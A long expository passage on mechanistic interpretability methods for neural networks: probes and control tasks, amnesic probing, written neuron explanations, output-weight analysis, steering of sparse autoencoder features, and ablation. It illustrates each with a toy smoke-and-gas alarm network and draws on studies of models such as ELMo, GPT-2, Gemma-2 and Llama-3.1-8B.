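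*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, notes that training a probe can be seen as estimating the mutual information between the activations and the property. The property's entropy minus the probe's expected loss is a lower bound on that information, so a successful probe shows that the information is there, but a probe may fail just because it is the wrong kind. For example, no linear probe on A and C can get more than 75% accuracy on "exactly one of smoke and gas", but a probe with a hidden layer can get 100%.

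The best possible probes on single neurons of the alarm network have these accuracies:

| Property | Guessing without a probe | A, B or D | C | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 50% | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Gas | 50% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Alarm | 75% | 75% | 75% | 100% |

Clancy's map has no measure of "best represented", but such scores could supply one. The researcher fixes a list of input properties and a list of output properties, then subtracts the unit's best score on the output list from its best score on the input list. A gets 100 − 75 = 25 points, which puts it on the input side, and T gets 75 − 100 = −25, which puts it on the output side.

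The raw percentages need a correction, because A's 75% on the alarm is no better than always guessing "alarm". The researcher can calculate the fraction of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy that the probe closes. A then scores 1 for smoke and 0 for the alarm, while T scores 0.5 for smoke or gas and 1 for the alarm. The difference is 1 for A and −0.5 for T, so both signs are the same as with the raw percentages.

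This is a workable measure for single neurons, but like simple agreement, it gives a tie for T if "smoke or gas" is on the input list. It also doesn't distinguish D from A, so the researcher has to use another test to exclude unused units.

The measure also behaves differently on whole layers. A linear probe that reads A and C with weights of 1 and a bias of −0.5 predicts the alarm perfectly, although no neuron in that layer has computed whether to sound it, because the probe does the same computation as T. The first layer scores 100% on smoke, gas and the alarm, while the second scores 75% on smoke and gas and 100% on the alarm. Information about the input is lost between the layers. Someone using probes on whole layers to find Clancy's divide should look for this loss, because the output may already be decodable before the divide.

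### Control tasks

A probe can learn part of a task itself, so a researcher needs to know how much of its accuracy reflects the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on its context. For comparison, they made a control task by randomly assigning one of the 45 part-of-speech labels to every word in the vocabulary. If "cat" was assigned label 17, it had that label wherever it appeared. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's label.

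Hewitt and Liang subtracted a probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real task. They call the difference selectivity, but it is a property of the probe and is unrelated to the class selectivity of a neuron.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
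| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 21 points higher on the random one. Its high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

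The control task also changed how ELMo's first and second layers compared. Linear probes for part of speech were slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between their accuracy on this task and on the control task was larger on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may have been more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to tell apart there. Someone using accuracy alone to locate part-of-speech recognition might therefore have picked the wrong layer.

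In the alarm network, the control task gives each of the four inputs a random yes-or-no label. A linear probe on A and C can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible labelings perfectly and gets 75% on the other two, for an average of 96.9%. Its perfect score on the alarm is therefore only about 3 points better than its score on random labels. A probe on A alone averages 75% on random labels, so its score on smoke is 25 points better. But a probe on D also gets 25 points. Control tasks can show that a probe is too powerful, but they can't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, warns that activations can hold such "leftover" information from earlier processing.

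*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticized the method, finding that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probe read a random model instead of a trained one. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, and subtracting it removes more than the probe's own contribution.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises the more basic objection that, if probing is meant to measure information, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can, because finding a structure in the representation is no different from learning the task. It also concludes that the vectors of models such as BERT and ELMo contain the same amount of information about a linguistic property as the original sentence.

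This seems right about information, but it makes information nearly useless for locating a function. If the sentence already contains all the information, finding some of it in a layer shows very little. Researchers usually want to know whether the property is in a form that later layers can easily read. That is a reason to limit the probe, and Harding's requirement that probes resemble the later layers gives a principled way to choose the limit.

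### Amnesic probing

To test for use, a researcher can remove the property that a probe has found and measure how much the network's behaviour suffers. This is amnesic probing. The method that Harding discusses for removing the property is iterative null-space projection:

1. Train a linear probe for the property, which gives a weight vector w.
2. Remove from every activation vector h the part that lies along w, so that h becomes h − ((w · h)/(w · w)) w.
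3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds.
4. Run the rest of the network on the altered activations and compare its output with the original.

The alarm network shows why the repetition matters. Its first layer has the activations (A, B, C, D) = (s, s, g, s). Suppose the first probe for smoke puts all its weight on D. Removing that direction leaves (s, s, g, 0), and the alarm works as before. A researcher who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use information about smoke. The next probe might weight A and B equally, and removing its direction leaves (0, 0, g, 0). No probe can then find smoke, and the alarm misses smoke whenever there is no gas, so its accuracy drops from 100% to 75%.

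The result shows that the network uses information about smoke from the first layer, but not which neurons supply it, because the procedure erased A, B and D together. The procedure would correctly find no effect if it were applied to D alone.

Removing any directions from a network's activations can do some harm. Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore compared the damage from removing the property's directions with the damage from removing the same number of random directions, a control that Harding also recommends. Harding cautions that the procedure removes only what linear probes can find, so non-linear probes can sometimes still recover the property. Harding also cautions that it can change other properties whose directions overlap with w, and these changes may be what causes a drop in performance.

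Amnesic probing can also give a positive result before the network has computed the property the probe predicts. A probe with T's weights, 1 on A, B and C and 0 on D, can predict the alarm from the first layer. Removing the probe's direction makes A + B + C equal to 0 on every input, so the alarm never sounds. This shows that the network needs the erased information, but the first layer contains only the inputs from which T later computes the alarm.

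A researcher can also edit a property instead of erasing it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses a model of a board game in which probes can read the colour of the tile on each square. When researchers changed the activations so that the probes read a white tile on one square instead of a black one, the model made moves better suited to a white tile. This is much stronger evidence than decoding, because the model responded to the content the probe had identified. However, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point to cases in which a linear probe is highly accurate but pushing activations along its direction does not reliably change behaviour.

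### Written explanations of neurons

A researcher can also start from a neuron and look for what activates it, instead of choosing a property and training a probe for it. She collects the inputs that activate the neuron most, and then a person or a language model writes a short explanation, such as "fires on names of rivers". This is easy to do for thousands of neurons, but top examples can be misleading.

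Suppose T output the sum A + B + C instead of comparing it with a threshold. Its activation would be 3 for smoke with gas, 2 for smoke alone, 1 for gas alone and 0 for neither. Either smoke or gas is enough to activate the neuron, but the top examples all contain both, so the obvious explanation from those examples is "smoke and gas together". This explanation fits the strongest activations but misses two thirds of the inputs that activate the neuron. A researcher can reduce this problem by including inputs that activate the neuron weakly and inputs that don't activate it.

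Huang and colleagues (2023) devised a stricter test. They treated an explanation as the claim that a neuron fires on all inputs that contain a certain concept and on no others. This can fail in either direction, and a test needs to look for both failures:

| Neuron and explanation | Predicted firings that happen | Actual firings that the explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| T, "smoke" | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
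| A, "smoke or gas" | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| T, "smoke or gas" | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

If the researcher checks only inputs with smoke, "smoke" looks like a perfect explanation of T. If she checks only inputs on which A fires, "smoke or gas" looks like a perfect explanation of A.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons had the causal role implied by the explanations. They replaced a neuron's activation with its value on an input that differed in the relevant concept, and checked whether the model's output changed to match. When they applied both tests to explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect.

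A high error rate shows that the explanation is wrong about when the neuron fires, but a causal effect can be missing even when the explanation perfectly describes what the neuron recognises. For example, "smoke" describes A without error, but replacing A's activation alone never changes the alarm, because B still carries the original value. Some of the missing effects in a large model with many overlapping neurons could have the same cause.

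Researchers commonly score an explanation by how well it predicts when the neuron or feature is active on new text. Joshi and colleagues classify such scores as evidence of association, which supports neither a causal role nor the claim that the feature corresponds to the concept in the explanation. They also cite Heap and colleagues (2025) for the finding that these scores can be high even on random structure. A score of 0.8 therefore means little until the researcher knows what the same procedure gives for a random baseline, which serves much the same purpose as a control task does for a probe.

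Even an explanation that beats the baseline may be one of several that fit. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic. If the two always change together in the data, no analysis of those data can establish which one a feature tracks. Similarly, in the building without a gas supply, the researcher can't tell whether "smoke" or "smoke or gas" is the right explanation of T without testing an input with gas and no smoke.

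## Testing for response with output weights and steering

An accurate explanation of when a neuron fires doesn't establish what its firing changes. In the alarm network, A and D both fire for smoke. If there is no smoke or gas, switching A on sounds the alarm, while switching D on does nothing. A claim about a neuron's response role is a claim that its activity causes a particular change in the output. Researchers test such claims mainly by reading the neuron's output weights to predict its effect, or by changing its activation and observing what the network does.

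### Reading what a neuron writes

To predict which tokens a neuron promotes, a researcher can skip the later layers and multiply its writing vector by the unembedding matrix directly. If nᵤ is the neuron's activation and vₜ is the unembedding vector for token t, the neuron changes the score of t by

nᵤ · (w_write,ᵤ · vₜ)

Suppose a neuron has writing weights (0, 0.5) and the vocabulary has three tokens: "dog" at (0, 1), "cat" at (0.5, 0.8) and "car" at (1, −1). The dot products are 0.5, 0.4 and −0.5, so the neuron promotes the two animals and suppresses "car". An activation of 2 changes the scores by 1, 0.8 and −1. In a real model, the researcher sorts the whole vocabulary by dot product and looks at both ends of the list. Gerstner and Schütze did this for OLMo-7B and found, among others, a neuron in layer 28 that promotes "review" and one in layer 29 that promotes "these".

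The method is quick because it doesn't require running the model on any text, but the sign is easy to get wrong. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found that in models with gated neurons, nearly half the components behind a prediction have negative activations. For those components, the tokens at the top of the list are the ones they suppress.

Oskin also found that the writing vector alone narrows a component's contribution only to about a seventh of the vocabulary. The rest of the narrowing depends on when the component fires. For example, a neuron might make both "dog" and "log" more likely but fire only in sentences about pets, where nothing else in the model makes "log" more likely.

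Neurons' contributions to a prediction also partly cancel out. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. A single prediction seems to depend on between 3,000 and 200,000 components if a researcher measures each component's share of all contributions for and against the token, but on dozens if she measures shares of the net contribution. Whether a neuron counts as helping to produce a word can therefore depend on which total the researcher divides by.

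### Effects through later layers and attention

The calculation covers only the direct path from the neuron to the output. In the alarm network, only T connects to the alarm, so the direct output weights are 1 for T and 0 for the other four neurons. A therefore looks the same as D, even though A can sound the alarm through T. A researcher can tell them apart by multiplying the weights along the path through T, which gives 1 × 1 = 1 for A and 0 × 1 = 0 for D. A transformer has far too many paths to follow, and the effect along each path depends on which other neurons are active.

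The omission matters most in early layers. In Oskin's main model, which has 12 layers, a vector written before the second layer kept only about a tenth of its direction by the time it reached the output, while one written in the last third of the layers kept up to eight tenths.

The unembedding matrix is also poorly suited to interpreting what middle layers pass to each other. Oskin used it to measure what components wrote, and used a table of token representations made for the later layer to measure what later components read. The correlation between the two was −0.02, which would suggest that the components are unrelated. It rose to 0.28 when Oskin used the later layer's table for both measurements.

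A neuron can also change where an attention head attends without promoting any token. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses weights to find neurons that write into GPT-2's induction heads, which help the model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Replacing the activations of the 1,000 most strongly connected neurons with their averages removed 19.5% of the model's gain from repeated text, while doing the same to random sets of 1,000 neurons removed 0.1%. Replacing only the top 100 removed less than 1%. The weights revealed an effect that a list of promoted tokens would have missed, but hundreds of neurons share that effect and no single neuron accounts for much of it.

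### Steering

In steering, a researcher adds a unit's writing direction to the residual stream and lets the rest of the network run:

h′ = h + c · w / |w|

Here h is the stream, w is the unit's writing vector and c is the strength. A negative c pushes the stream in the opposite direction. Any change in the output includes the indirect effects that the output weights leave out.

In the alarm network, steering a neuron means adding c to its activation. When there is no smoke or gas, adding 1 to A, B, C or T sounds the alarm, and adding 1 to D does nothing. This correctly separates D from the others, but not A from T. Adding 1 to A has the same effect as real smoke, as we would expect of any smoke detector that the network uses. So steering shows what effects a unit can have, but a unit with a recognition role can also have large effects.

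Steering can also produce activations that never occur naturally. Suppose there is gas but no smoke, and the researcher subtracts 1 from A. A becomes −1, the sum A + B + C falls from 1 to 0, and the alarm goes silent. Taken at face value, this suggests that the smoke neuron helps to detect gas.

Steering with a large strength causes a similar problem. If D also fed into T with a weight of 0.1, D would still make no difference on any of the four inputs, but adding 10 to D would set off the alarm. To support a claim about ordinary inputs, a researcher should therefore check that the effect also appears at activations the unit reaches on those inputs.

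### Input scores and output scores

Most of the steering experiments discussed here use sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. Each feature has a reading vector, which determines when it is active, and a writing vector, which it adds to the stream. People usually choose a feature to steer with by looking at the text that activates it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, by Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov, tests whether this is a good way to choose.

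For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its writing vector promotes most. The input score, which came up earlier as a possible measure for Clancy's map, is the fraction of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list. The output score comes from a steering experiment. They gave the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and added ten times the strongest feature activation to the feature they were testing. They then took whichever listed token the model ranked highest as the next token and computed:

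P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

output score = P with steering − P without steering

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and steering moves the best listed token from rank 2,000 to rank 1 and raises its probability from 0.00001 to 0.8. The output score is then about 0.8. Rank makes little difference, since the first factor is 0.99 even at rank 1,000. The score is therefore roughly how much steering raises the probability of the most likely token on the list.

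One of their examples is a feature in layer 22 whose list consists of forms of "hair". It has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. A feature in layer 8, which fires on forms of "primary", has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school".

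In the second result, the model continued as if it had just read "primary", much as the alarm network acts as if there were smoke when a researcher switches on A. This is good evidence that the feature has a recognition role and that later layers use it. A low output score shows only that steering fails to produce the listed tokens, and steering can still have other effects, as it did here.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in total. Most scored near zero on at least one of the two measures, and only a few scored high on both. Even the exceptions often behaved like the "primary" feature. For example, one that fires on "contact" made the model write "lenses", which was lower down the same list.

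Few features score high on both measures, partly because doing so requires a feature to fire on a word and make the same word likely to come next, and text seldom repeats a word immediately. The result therefore supports a distinction between features that track the last token and features that promote the next one, but it provides little evidence about features for broader properties, such as tone or topic.

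Output scores helped to choose features for steering. Without selection, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. Using only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. Discarding features at random made no significant difference. This test is somewhat circular, because the output score already measures whether steering promotes tokens on the list.

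A better test is AxBench, a benchmark that also scores whether the text expresses a concept, reads fluently and follows instructions. These are some of the results for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Features, as AxBench originally reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
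| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the original AxBench scores. Compared with their own repetition of the experiment, selection improved the score by a factor of about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The second comparison is fairer because only the selection differs.

### Tokens recognised, tokens promoted and attention

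Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, avoid the input score's dependence on promoted tokens by treating reading and writing separately. They compute three things from the weights alone:

- **Tokens recognised:** the feature's reading vector multiplied by the embedding of each token, which is the vector that represents the token when it enters the model.
- **Tokens promoted:** the feature's writing vector multiplied by the unembedding matrix.
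- **Part in attention:** the writing vector multiplied by the query and key weights of each attention head in the next layer.

An attention head compares a query from one token with keys from that token and earlier ones, and takes information from the tokens whose keys match best. A feature can change which tokens its own token attends to by changing the query, and how much later tokens attend to its own token by changing the key.

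Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if a few tokens dominate the list. They set the threshold for each of these three measures so that half the features in one chosen layer pass it. The share of semantic features is therefore useful for comparing layers but has little meaning by itself.

They then checked the predictions by setting features to zero on the text that activated them most. In 88–100% of pairs, removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable non-semantic feature did, and the median changes were between 0.8 and 7.1. Removing features with a predicted role in attention changed the next layer's attention much more than removing comparable features did.

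These are good tests of how features affect the model's output. They don't test the list of tokens that activate a feature, because zeroing the feature removes its effect without showing what activated it. Liu and Deng acknowledge this. Changing a token's score is also easier than changing the text the model generates. Raising the score by 0.8 roughly doubles the token's odds, so a token with a one-in-a-million chance would still almost never appear.

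### Steering grids

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue that steering one feature at one strength tests only one cell of a grid. The grid's columns are different strengths, and its rows are a single feature, several features together, and random directions that distort the stream by the same amount.

One of the features they tested, in Qwen3-1.7B, had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because it fired most strongly on phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts". They steered the model with it while asking questions such as "Are you sentient?" and counted how many of 96 answers at each strength contained a disclaimer:

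| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

If the feature caused disclaimers, adding more of it should not remove them. But at +500, the model described itself as deep in contemplation instead of giving a disclaimer. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes when the feature is usually active, not what it causes.

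However, the strengths are very large. A strength of 500 adds a vector about a third as long as the average residual stream vector at that layer, which has a length of about 1,577. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words, compared with 89 without steering. A standard check for loops flagged none of the 96, so researchers who rely on such checks can mistake damaged text for a response.

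Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen consider their result on Gemma-2-2B cleaner. Steering a feature with a similar label at a strength of −200 reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share of answers written as "we" from 5.6% to 100%. Nearly all of this text was fluent. But if the label is right, subtracting the feature should reduce disclaimers, and the model has to write something in their place, so the result hardly contradicts the label. The Qwen result does contradict it, but comes mostly from damaged text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also searched Qwen's 50 top-ranked features for the same kind of switch and found no other convincing case.

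Their experiments with several features are more persuasive. Subtracting any one of three features at a strength of 500 left Qwen's recipes and car instructions intact. Subtracting all three together produced a recipe with the usual layout but meaningless codes instead of ingredients in 7 of 72 texts. The same thing happened in 6 of 2,400 texts with random directions that distorted the stream equally, and in none of 360 with other sets of three features. The random directions did reduce the variety of words, so a researcher needs such a control before attributing damage to a particular feature. The result resembles the way A and B compensate for each other in the alarm network.

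### How a neuron's reading and writing weights compare

None of these measures directly compares the direction a unit reads with the direction it writes. Gerstner and Schütze do this for neurons with the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

For example, the neuron in the first section that changed the stream from (3, 1) to (3, 2) had reading weights (1, −1) and writing weights (0, 0.5), which gives a cosine of −0.71. Its weighted sum was 2 before the change and would be 1 afterwards, so the neuron reduced the amount of the detected direction in the stream. Gerstner and Schütze call this depletion. They call it enrichment when a neuron adds more of what it detected.

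The gated neurons of recent models have two reading vectors: the gate vector, whose weighted sum goes through the non-linearity, and the input vector, whose weighted sum doesn't. Gerstner and Schütze compare each reading vector with the writing vector and count a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is beyond 0.5 or −0.5. This gives six classes:

| Cosine of input and writing vectors | Gate also lies along the writing vector | Gate does not |
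|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | depletion | conditional depletion |
| Between | proportional change | orthogonal output |

A conditional enrichment neuron might add more of the "review" direction, mainly when its gate detects that the next word should be a verb. A proportional change neuron detects "review" with its gate, and its input vector determines how much of "review" it adds or subtracts. An orthogonal output neuron writes a direction different from both directions it reads. The sign of the gate's cosine doesn't matter, because reversing both the input and output vectors doesn't change the neuron's behaviour.

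Gerstner and Schütze classified every neuron in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In Llama-3.2-3B, which they consider representative, 25% of neurons wrote along a direction they read, with up to 50% doing so in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the median cosine between input and writing vectors was positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end.

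The percentages depend heavily on the threshold. Two random vectors with 3,000 entries almost always have a cosine between −0.06 and 0.06, so a cosine of 0.3 is very unlikely to arise by chance, yet a neuron with that cosine counts as orthogonal. The change in the median doesn't depend on the threshold.

This change doesn't show that recognition gives way to response, because the cosine measures only whether a neuron adds to or subtracts from a direction, and the direction can stand for something in the input or something in the output. Neurons in the same class can therefore have different roles. An early enrichment neuron might have a recognition role, strengthening the information that the text contains "review", while the enrichment neuron in layer 28 of OLMo-7B has a response role, strengthening the prediction that "review" comes next.

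### Whether recognition gives way to response with depth

Studies of which tokens a neuron promotes give better evidence on depth. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) identified prediction neurons, which promote a coherent set of tokens, and suppression neurons, which make such a set less likely. According to Gerstner and Schütze, these neurons tend to appear in the last layers, but the whole classification covers only 1–5% of neurons.

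Lad and colleagues (2024) divided a model's processing into stages of inference. These include feature engineering, which builds up information about the text, and the later stage of residual sharpening, which removes information not needed to predict the next token. Arad and colleagues report that Lad and colleagues found that prediction neurons appear after about half of the layers.

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that enrichment neurons do the feature engineering and depletion neurons do the sharpening. This is plausible, but they had planned, not run, the ablation experiments that would test it. The pattern also doesn't hold for all transformers. In GPT-2, whose neurons have no gates, most depletion neurons are in earlier layers, according to Gurnee and colleagues' results.

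The studies of sparse autoencoder features show a clearer change across layers. In both Gemma-2 models, Arad and colleagues found that input scores were high and output scores were near zero in the first half of the layers. In the last third, input scores were near zero and output scores were much higher. Liu and Deng found a similar change in Llama-3.1-8B. Features with a coherent list of recognised tokens were common in the first layers and almost disappeared after the first third. The share of features with a coherent list of promoted tokens rose from near zero to more than 50% in the last layer.

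In Gemma-2, Liu and Deng found many features with coherent promoted tokens in both the early and late layers. This is probably because Gemma-2 uses the same matrix to represent tokens at the input and to score them at the output. An early feature that detects "primary" and writes a similar vector therefore seems to promote "primary". These apparent early predictions disappear in Llama-3.1-8B, which uses separate matrices.

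This also affects the input score, which compares activating tokens with promoted ones. It finds early recognition features in Gemma-2 probably because the two matrices are the same, and it might miss them in Llama-3.1-8B. Arad and colleagues tested only Gemma-2.

Both studies also found a middle region of the network where neither inputs nor outputs describe features well. In Gemma-2, features there have low input and output scores. In Llama-3.1-8B, both kinds of semantic feature fall below 1% around layer 11. Liu and Deng found that features have the greatest potential role in attention in the middle layers, so these features may help move information between tokens. They may also recognise or promote things that a short list of tokens can't capture, such as an argument or a tone of voice.

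The trend partly reflects the methods. A late feature has few layers after it to convert its output into tokens, so it has to write something close to a token direction to affect the model's output. An early feature could be just as important to a response but write in a form that only later layers can use. Comparing reading vectors with input embeddings creates the opposite bias, because the stream is most similar to those embeddings at the beginning. The results are therefore stronger evidence of a change from input tokens to output tokens than of a change from recognition to response in general.

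Other approaches give less orderly results. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) examines groups of features for concepts, such as China or red, and for relations, such as facts about countries or the language to translate into. Most relation groups lie in the last quarter to half of the layers, but the China group spans nearly all layers and the Nigeria group is mainly in the early and middle layers. Within the relation groups, features in later layers had more effect for country facts and the past tense, while those in earlier layers did for translation and capitalisation.

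*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compares the errors that models make after damage at different depths. Several problems with meaning, including invented words, came mostly from damage to the first half of the layers. This fits the idea that early layers compute the text's meaning, but damage to an early layer also affects everything after it. For example, switching off A and B prevents the alarm, even though the damage is to recognition.

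### Clancy's predictions against this evidence

Clancy predicts that units after the last cluster of triggers represent responses better than they represent the input. The results on Llama-3.1-8B and the output scores in Gemma-2 are compatible with this but don't confirm it, because no one located the triggers and both studies measure only tokens. The middle region is also compatible with Clancy's expectation that the divide may be gradual, but it would look the same if the features there had no good description in tokens.

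He also predicts that detectors on the output side read combinations of output decisions and suppress or add to them. Some of Gerstner and Schütze's examples look like this. The neuron that promotes "these" is active when words such as "nowadays" are among the model's likely next words but "these" is not yet, perhaps because "these days" would fit. Its two reading vectors check for this in different ways, which resembles a detector that needs several signals at once. But Gerstner and Schütze chose neurons for their interpretable effects on tokens, and all their main examples come from the last few layers, so the examples can't show how common such neurons are or whether detectors elsewhere do something else.

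The prediction that pathways from separate situations converge on shared responses has weaker support. A late group of past-tense features works for many verbs, which is the kind of reuse Clancy has in mind. However, the study of these groups doesn't trace separate pathways into a trigger, and a group of features can serve many verbs without their pathways converging on a single unit.

Clancy predicts an early cluster of triggers that remove irrelevant variation. Features such as the one for "primary", which covers different capitalisations and spacings of the word, are compatible with this prediction. Only one variant can occupy a position at a time, and each may be enough to activate the feature by itself, as a trigger requires. No one has checked whether each variant is enough, or whether such features cluster early because they remove irrelevant variation.

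Two predictions remain untested: that detectors become markedly fewer at the divide, and that the last cluster of triggers marks the start of the output side. Testing them requires counting detectors and triggers, but none of these studies measured how often a unit's inputs are active together or how the unit's firing rate compares with theirs. Clancy's remaining prediction, that every structure occurs on both sides, is also untested.

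Liu and Deng's work makes the two untested predictions easier to check. They located the change in Llama-3.1-8B from weights alone, while Clancy defines detectors and triggers largely by firing rates. A researcher could therefore avoid the circularity in Clancy's predictions by taking layer 11 as a provisional divide and counting the structures on either side.

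## Ablation and whether the network needs a neuron

Steering shows what happens when a researcher adds activity to a unit. Ablation shows what the network loses without the unit's usual activation. The ablation effect is the change in some stated measure m:

ablation effect = m(network with the unit's activation replaced) − m(intact network)

Researchers can measure the effect of an ablation by the change in accuracy, or in the gap between the scores of a right and a wrong answer. Anyone who claims that the network needs a unit also has to state what replaced the unit's activation, because a unit can look essential under one replacement and useless under another.

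### Choosing the replacement

In this table, a(x) is the unit's activation on input x.

| Replacement | New activation | What the test asks |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the unit contributes nothing? |
| Mean | the average of a(x) over the test inputs | What does the network lose if the unit stops varying? |
| Resampled | a(x′) for a random input x′ | What happens if the unit's activation comes from an unrelated input? |
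| Counterfactual | a(x′) for an x′ that matches x except in the information under test | What happens if the unit lacks that one piece of information? |
| Optimal constant | a*, the constant that does least harm | How well can the rest of the network do without information from the unit? |

Zero is a natural ablation value for a ReLU neuron, which outputs zero whenever it doesn't fire, but not for an attention head, whose output is almost never exactly zero.

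The optimal constant comes from Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They define it as

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(Mₐ(x), M(x))

where M(x) is the intact network's output, Mₐ(x) is its output with the unit fixed at a, and L is the loss. In practice they search for a* by gradient descent.

They argue that a replacement can do harm by deleting information that later layers needed or by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. Only the harm from deletion shows what the unit contributed. Zero, the mean, a resampled value and a* all delete everything the unit carries about the current input, so differences between their effects must come from spoofing. No replacement of this kind can do less harm than a*, the least harmful constant, because resampling averages the harm from many constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest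 member.

Li and Janson compared the replacements on indirect-object identification, the name task mentioned earlier. GPT-2 small is given a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Anna gave the key to" and should continue with "Tom". For the median component, the optimal constant did only 11% as much harm as zero, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as the mean. So most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from the choice of zero as the replacement. The optimal constant did 89% as much harm as counterfactual replacement, but counterfactual replacement requires a well-matched input for every sentence, which is hard or impossible to construct for some tasks.

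### Ablating the alarm network

The alarm network shows how much the replacement can matter even when accuracy doesn't change:

| Neurons | Replacement | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or D alone | zero or mean | none | 100% |
| A and B | zero | misses smoke without gas | 75% |
| A and B | mean (0.5 each) | sounds with neither smoke nor gas | 75% |
| A and B | both resampled from the same input | each of those errors, half the time | 75% |
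| C | zero or mean | misses gas without smoke | 75% |
| T | zero | misses everything | 25% |

Setting A and B to their mean of 0.5 makes their sum 1, which is enough to activate T, so the alarm always sounds. Setting them to 0 causes a miss instead. Someone who tried only zero might conclude that A and B switch the alarm on, while someone who tried only the mean might conclude that they keep it quiet. Accuracy is 75% in both cases because a network without information about smoke gives the same answer for smoke alone and clean air, so it gets exactly one of them right. A researcher should therefore report which errors an ablation causes as well as how many.

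The optimal constant doesn't settle the matter, because many constants can be optimal. If both errors are equally bad, every constant is optimal. If a missed fire counts ten times as much as a false alarm, any constants that add up to at least 1 are optimal.

Resampling A alone gives a different result from zeroing it. When there is no smoke or gas, a value from a smoky input sets A to 1 and sounds the alarm, so accuracy falls to 87.5% on average. In Li and Janson's terms this is pure spoofing, since B still carries all the information that A had. It is still useful, because it shows that T reads A, which zero and mean ablation fail to show. Resampling D never has any effect.

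### From no loss to no function

People are often tempted to conclude that a unit with no ablation effect has no function. Written out in full, the inference is:

1. If the unit does F, the network needs the unit in order to do F.
2. If the network needs the unit for F, replacing the unit's activation will stop the network from doing F.
3. If the network stops doing F, the measure will fall.
4. The measure did not fall.
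5. Therefore, the unit does not do F.

The argument is valid, so if its conclusion is false, a premise must be false. Redundancy makes the first premise false, because A signals smoke to T even though B's signal would be enough. Zeroing D gives the same result, but the conclusion is true of D. The experiment shows only that the network doesn't need A while B is working.

The second premise can fail if the replacement is close to the value the neuron would have had anyway. Suppose there is smoke on 90% of inputs and gas on half of them, independently. Setting A and B to their mean of 0.9 makes the alarm sound every time, which is right on 95% of inputs. Zeroing them gives 55%. No constant does better than 95%, so optimal ablation would make the pair look almost unimportant, because smoke is present on most inputs.

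The third premise depends on the test inputs and the measure. In the building without a gas supply, zeroing C causes no measured loss because nobody has tested the network on gas. An average can also hide a loss on some inputs if the network improves on others.

### Self-repair

B does the same thing whether or not A works. In language models, components can also change what they do after an ablation, which restores part of the lost performance. Researchers call this self-repair.

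*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the original study of indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small, found name mover heads, which write the correct name to the output. It also found backup name mover heads, which do not normally do this on the task but take over when a researcher ablates the name movers.

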